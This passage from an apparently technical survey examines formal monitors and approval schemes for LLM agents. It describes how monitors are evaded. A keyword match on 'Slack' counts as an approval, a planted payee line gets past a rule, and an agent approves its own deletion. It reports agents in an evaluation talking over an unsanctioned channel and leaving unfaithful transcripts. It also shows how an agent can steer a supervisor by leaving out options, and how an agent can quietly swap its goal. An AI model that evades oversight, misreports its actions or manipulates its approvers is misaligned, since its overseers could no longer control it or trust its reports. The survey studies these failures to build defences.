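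In Zhu and Wang's system, a human or a trusted service first approves a contract for the whole task. The contract lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resource limits and any duties, such as a review. The agent must then submit evidence for each new subgoal, each replacement for an old one and each task that it delegates. A checker outside the agent tests whether:

- the parent goal and the contract still allow every sequence of actions that the subgoal could produce, given what has already happened;
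- none of these sequences reaches a forbidden state;
- the subgoals together stay within the parent's resource limits;
- every outstanding duty remains, unless there is evidence that someone has carried it out;
- finishing the subgoals would achieve the parent goal;
- the evidence matches the current policy and the current state of the world.

The first test again checks containment, but for sequences instead of single requests. Each subgoal's sequences must lie within its parent's, so even a subgoal of a subgoal stays within the contract. The fifth test catches an agent that replaces its goal with an easier one. In the second plan of the release example, the agent replaced the original goal with "production responds", which it could achieve without a review.

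The resource test is needed because subagents can each stay within a limit but exceed it together. If an agent with a refund budget of $500 gives two subagents $500 each, each subagent's policy lies within the agent's, but they can spend $1,000 between them. The checker compares the total with the agent's budget. It also considers every order in which parallel subgoals might act, which soon takes a lot of computation, since two subgoals with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

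If the policy or a relevant fact changes after approval, the evidence expires and the agent must get the plan authorised again. The system also checks each action again just before it takes effect.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of cases, each with one acceptable plan and one that had drifted from the task. Their system let none of the drifted plans reach a forbidden state and completed all 48 acceptable ones. A simpler monitor that tracked the full history of actions blocked every forbidden sequence, but it allowed all the actions in 11 cases where the violation lay elsewhere, such as in resource use or outdated evidence. The extra tests therefore help in cases that fit the model, but the study didn't measure how often real agents drift or how well people would write contracts for open-ended work.

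The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the checker and that the model covers the action's effects. It also covers only one principal with one contract, so it doesn't apply to two companies' agents working on a shared task.

Even with these assumptions, the checker can block a harmful combination only if the contract rules it out. If the contract had neither forbidden unreviewed software in production nor required a review, the second plan could have passed. Some harm doesn't come from a forbidden combination. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks in which a seller tricks a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product over other valid options. The agent has permission to buy any of them, so the purchase complies with the policy.

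## Where formal enforcement falls short for LLM agents

The guarantees for monitors and policies are stated in terms of symbols such as "refund" and "approved". They assume that these symbols match real events, that the formula means what its author intended, that every action passes through the check, and that an approval reflects someone's judgement. There is now evidence of how each assumption fails.

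### Guessing what a tool does from its name

A shop with ten tools can label each one by hand as a refund, an approval or something else, but a monitor that has to work with any agent needs a way to label tools automatically. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a monitor works when it relies on the tools' names.

Five general rules each require an approval at some point before a risky kind of action: destroying data, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending information out, or changing a device or setting. A tool belongs to one of these kinds if its name contains a listed word, such as "delete" or "transfer". It counts as an approval if its name contains a word such as "confirm" or "authorize".

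The researchers then replayed recorded runs through this monitor. Some came from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, and others from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that combine tool calls which look harmless one at a time. For STAC, they also ran the rules on MonPoly, an existing monitor for a version of MTL that can refer to data, and it flagged exactly the same runs. Because the runs were recorded, the results show what a monitor would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

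| Recorded runs | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | None in the collection |

The AgentDojo figures provide little evidence about temporal logic because the runs contain no approvals. The user writes one message at the start and cannot respond to anything the agent proposes. The condition "approved earlier" is therefore never true, and the payment rule flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter would give the same verdicts.

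It also means many of the false alarms aren't really errors, because the agent made a payment without approval, which the rule forbids. In a deployed system, the 79.2% for banking would be roughly the share of ordinary tasks that interrupt someone at least once. Approvals do appear when the user stays in the conversation. In τ-bench, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

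Some of the patterns matched the wrong tool names. The list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matches the end of "Slack". All 595 calls to invite_user_to_slack and remove_user_from_slack therefore counted as approvals, and each one stopped the monitor from raising alerts for the rest of that run. The word "authorize" matched list_authorized_personnel, which only looks up names, and "transaction" caused tools that list past transactions to be classified as payments. Correcting these errors raised detection across AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

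Even the corrected list matched a human labeller's classifications for only 47 of 54 tools. Using the human labels for those tools raised detection to 79.9% but also raised false alarms to 43.9% of harmless runs, so better labels alone don't make such general rules usable.

A more serious problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, a STAC run in which the agent calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes something. The monitor counts the first call as an approval and raises no alarm. The paper presents this run as satisfying the rule, but the agent made the confirming call itself, and every STAC run is an attack.

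Rules that use more of the trace can be more precise. Kekatos and colleagues tried one that flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. It flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% under the general payment rule, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. The monitor also could not distinguish real account data from text that looked like it, so one planted line naming the attacker's account let through 94% of the attacks it had flagged.

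The fix was to trust a payee only if the agent's own lookup returned the name. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the other figures didn't change. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still succeed.

An LLM can replace the word list. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases, its labels matched those of human labellers on the main action for 90 and on the full set of actions for 69. If the classifier is unsure, the system asks the user, but if it is confident and wrong, the system applies the wrong rule. Hand labelling is safer where it's practical, as it is for AgentDojo's 68 tools, but some agents discover new tools while they run, so not all of their tools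 can be labelled in advance.

### Formulas that mean something else

Correct labels don't help if the formula is wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate English sentences about coloured lights into LTL and to explain LTL formulas in English. A class of 57 students got 47% of the translations into LTL wrong, and 29 researchers who had used LTL before got 28% wrong. Explaining formulas was easier, with error rates of 23% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

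The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G, as Rodrigues did in the drone models. Without G, the shop's rule would apply only to the first event of a session and would allow every refund after it.

Other mistakes involved "until". Some students wrote G red U ¬red. By the usual definition of "until", this formula is true of any run that starts with the red light off, because there is then no earlier step at which "always red" must hold. Greenman and colleagues, who study these misconceptions, mistakenly describe it as impossible to satisfy.

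Companies may prefer to have an LLM write the formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the formulas were correct. If errors were independent, a model that gets 83% right would translate every rule in a ten-rule manual correctly about 16% of the time. The six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

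The two hardest requirements were both about authority. One allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical wrong answer, in simplified form, was:

G (¬exception → X override allowed)

This requires the override to be available when no exception applies but requires nothing during an exception, so a system that always allows the override would satisfy it. The specification also needs G (exception → ¬override allowed). A similar mistake in the shop's rule would turn "a refund requires approval" into "approval requires a refund", which an agent could satisfy while paying out any number of unapproved refunds.

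The other requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could only listen. Models often wrote a rule for the speaker and left out the one for the listeners, or the reverse. 27% of the translations were correct.

Automatic checks catch few of these errors. On a different test, 86.2% of the formulas from the translation system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. More than half of the formulas therefore passed all three checks but had the wrong meaning.

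A stronger check is to compare the formula's verdicts on example runs with what the rule's author wants. MENTOR does this with LLMs. One translates the company's manual into formulas, and a second invents runs and labels each as allowed or forbidden according to the manual. An ordinary program compares the labels with the formulas' verdicts, and the models revise whatever doesn't match. Anand and colleagues say agreement is some evidence of a correct translation but doesn't prove it. The test won't catch a sentence that both models misread in the same way.

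Someone who knows the business could label the runs instead, without reading any logic. A shop manager would probably object to seeing "approval, refund, refund" marked as allowed.

### Channels the monitor doesn't see

A correct formula still constrains only the events that reach the monitor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to be isolated from one another in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned channel, and that some of their transcripts were not faithful records. In such a case, a recorded trace can satisfy a rule such as G (act → approved) even if the agents broke it in actions that are missing or misrecorded.

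Users also weaken enforcement themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users of its coding agent had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, so in practice they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

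A sandbox reduces the problem by closing every channel except those on a list. Operating-system-level monitoring, as in Tether, also helps because it records what a program does rather than relying on the agent's transcript.

After the incident, OpenAI said it had hardened its research environments and expanded its monitoring coverage, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. OpenAI's incident report lists alignment and incident response alongside containment and monitoring. That seems sensible, since alignment can make an agent less likely to try to escape containment, and incident response limits the damage if it does escape.

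Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes also have to leave some channels open, and those can allow more than the designer intended, as git did in the OpenShell example.

### People approve almost everything

A monitor can make sure that no refund goes out until a supervisor clicks "approve", but it can't make the supervisor read the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

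To test whether people notice dangerous commands, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own files, but it's hard to explain the whole gap that way. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

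Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving any sign in the code.

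Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. This may be because they use agents more, but the result gives little reason to think warnings alone would help.

In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, so people do distinguish between actions. But 57.0% were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Such trust is a poor guide when an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads.

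Yan found that reducing the number of prompts, the obvious remedy, can backfire. In the experiment, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

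The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the group that judged every action, and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

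The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the people with rules approved more. It does show that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to more careful decisions, and that letting users write a policy doesn't help much if most of the policy is "ask me later". But a monitor can enforce a rule of "never" without anyone's attention.

Approval may work better for larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they noticed a danger, but they are at least reading it. A designer could therefore ask people to approve a plan, have a monitor keep the agent within it, and prompt them again only before irreversible actions.

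### Choosing what the approver sees

Even an attentive supervisor can have little control over the result. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes formal authority from effective influence. Whoever selects the evidence and options can shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

Suppose a customer complains about a broken $800 appliance. The supervisor's first choice is to send a spare part, followed by refunding $200, refunding the full $800, and, only as a last resort, refusing. The agent decides which of these options to mention.

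| Options the agent presents | What the supervisor chooses |
|---|---|
| Spare part, $200, $800, refuse | Spare part |
| $200, $800, refuse | $200 |
| $800, refuse | $800 |

The approval rule holds in every row. The ATL formula ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩G ¬refund is also true, because the supervisor can always refuse. But that formula allows the supervisor to choose anything. If the model instead contains a supervisor who always picks the best option on the screen, then ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F refund($800) is also true, because the agent can bring about the full refund by leaving out the alternatives.

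Zheng, Pan and Lan argue that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise, approval may become a formality, and the person takes the blame for something they couldn't control. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence score hasn't reliably improved joint human-AI decisions.

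For refunds, ordinary software could list the shop's standard remedies and take the facts of the case from the order database, so that the supervisor wouldn't depend on the agent's summary. A monitor could block any approval request that leaves out the remedies or the facts. This is much harder when nobody can list the options in advance, as when an agent proposes a way to fix a bug.

### No list of states to search

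The flight guidance logic that Lüttgen and Carreno checked had only 242 states. An LLM has no comparable list of states. If its vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

Model checkers can handle very large systems by leaving out details that don't affect the property being checked, so size isn't the whole problem. To do this for an LLM, engineers would need a description of which details of a prompt can't affect whether the model requests a refund, and nobody has one.

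LLM agents are also harder to repair. When Rushby's search found a fault in the altitude capture logic, the counterexample led to a particular rule that could be changed. A bad run by an LLM can't be traced to a rule in the same way, and retraining the model to prevent that run may change its behaviour elsewhere.

Engineers can still verify the system around the LLM by modeling the LLM as a component that may send any message at any time. If a property of the system holds with that component, it holds with any LLM. MENTOR's game similarly lets the agent choose any call that the company's rules allow, and its finite set of states comes from those rules.

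The replacement component may also do nothing, so a proof of this kind can't show that an agent will ask for help. A monitor can make up for this when the rule depends on an amount, like the shop's $500 limit. But if the rule is to escalate when unsure, no event in the trace marks when the model becomes unsure. Kekatos and colleagues note that their monitors don't observe or constrain the model's internal reasoning. A designer could require the agent to report its confidence, but the rule would then depend on that report being accurate.

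| Method from aviation | Can engineers use it for LLM agents? |
|---|---|
| Checking how command passes between two computers | Yes, for the messages between the agent's program, the approval service and the tools |
| A monitor that overrides an unverified controller | Yes, if the monitor has a safe action to fall back on |
| Checking explicit rules about which command takes priority | Yes, for permission and delegation policies |
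| Listing every way the automation can change mode | Only for the surrounding program |
| Proving that a copilot's decision rules meet its contract | No, because an LLM has no readable decision rules |
| Searching for mismatches between the machine's state and the operator's beliefs | Only for states that the surrounding program records, such as whether a request is pending |

The protocol work may be the most directly useful. If a supervisor withdraws an approval while the agent's refund call is on its way to the payment service, the service may act on an outdated record, as one guidance computer did after two quick presses of the transfer switch. A model checker can search for such cases without any information about the LLM.

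The monitor needs more care. Refusing works as a default for refunds, but stopping an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database may be worse than letting it finish. A sent email can't be reliably recalled, so it has no equivalent of the F-16's recovery manoeuvre, and the monitor must allow or block the message before it is sent.

Searches for mode confusion lose the most power when applied to LLM agents, because researchers have to guess both what the agent will do and which changes the person will miss. In aviation, they could list everything the autopilot might do and had to guess only which changes the pilot would miss.
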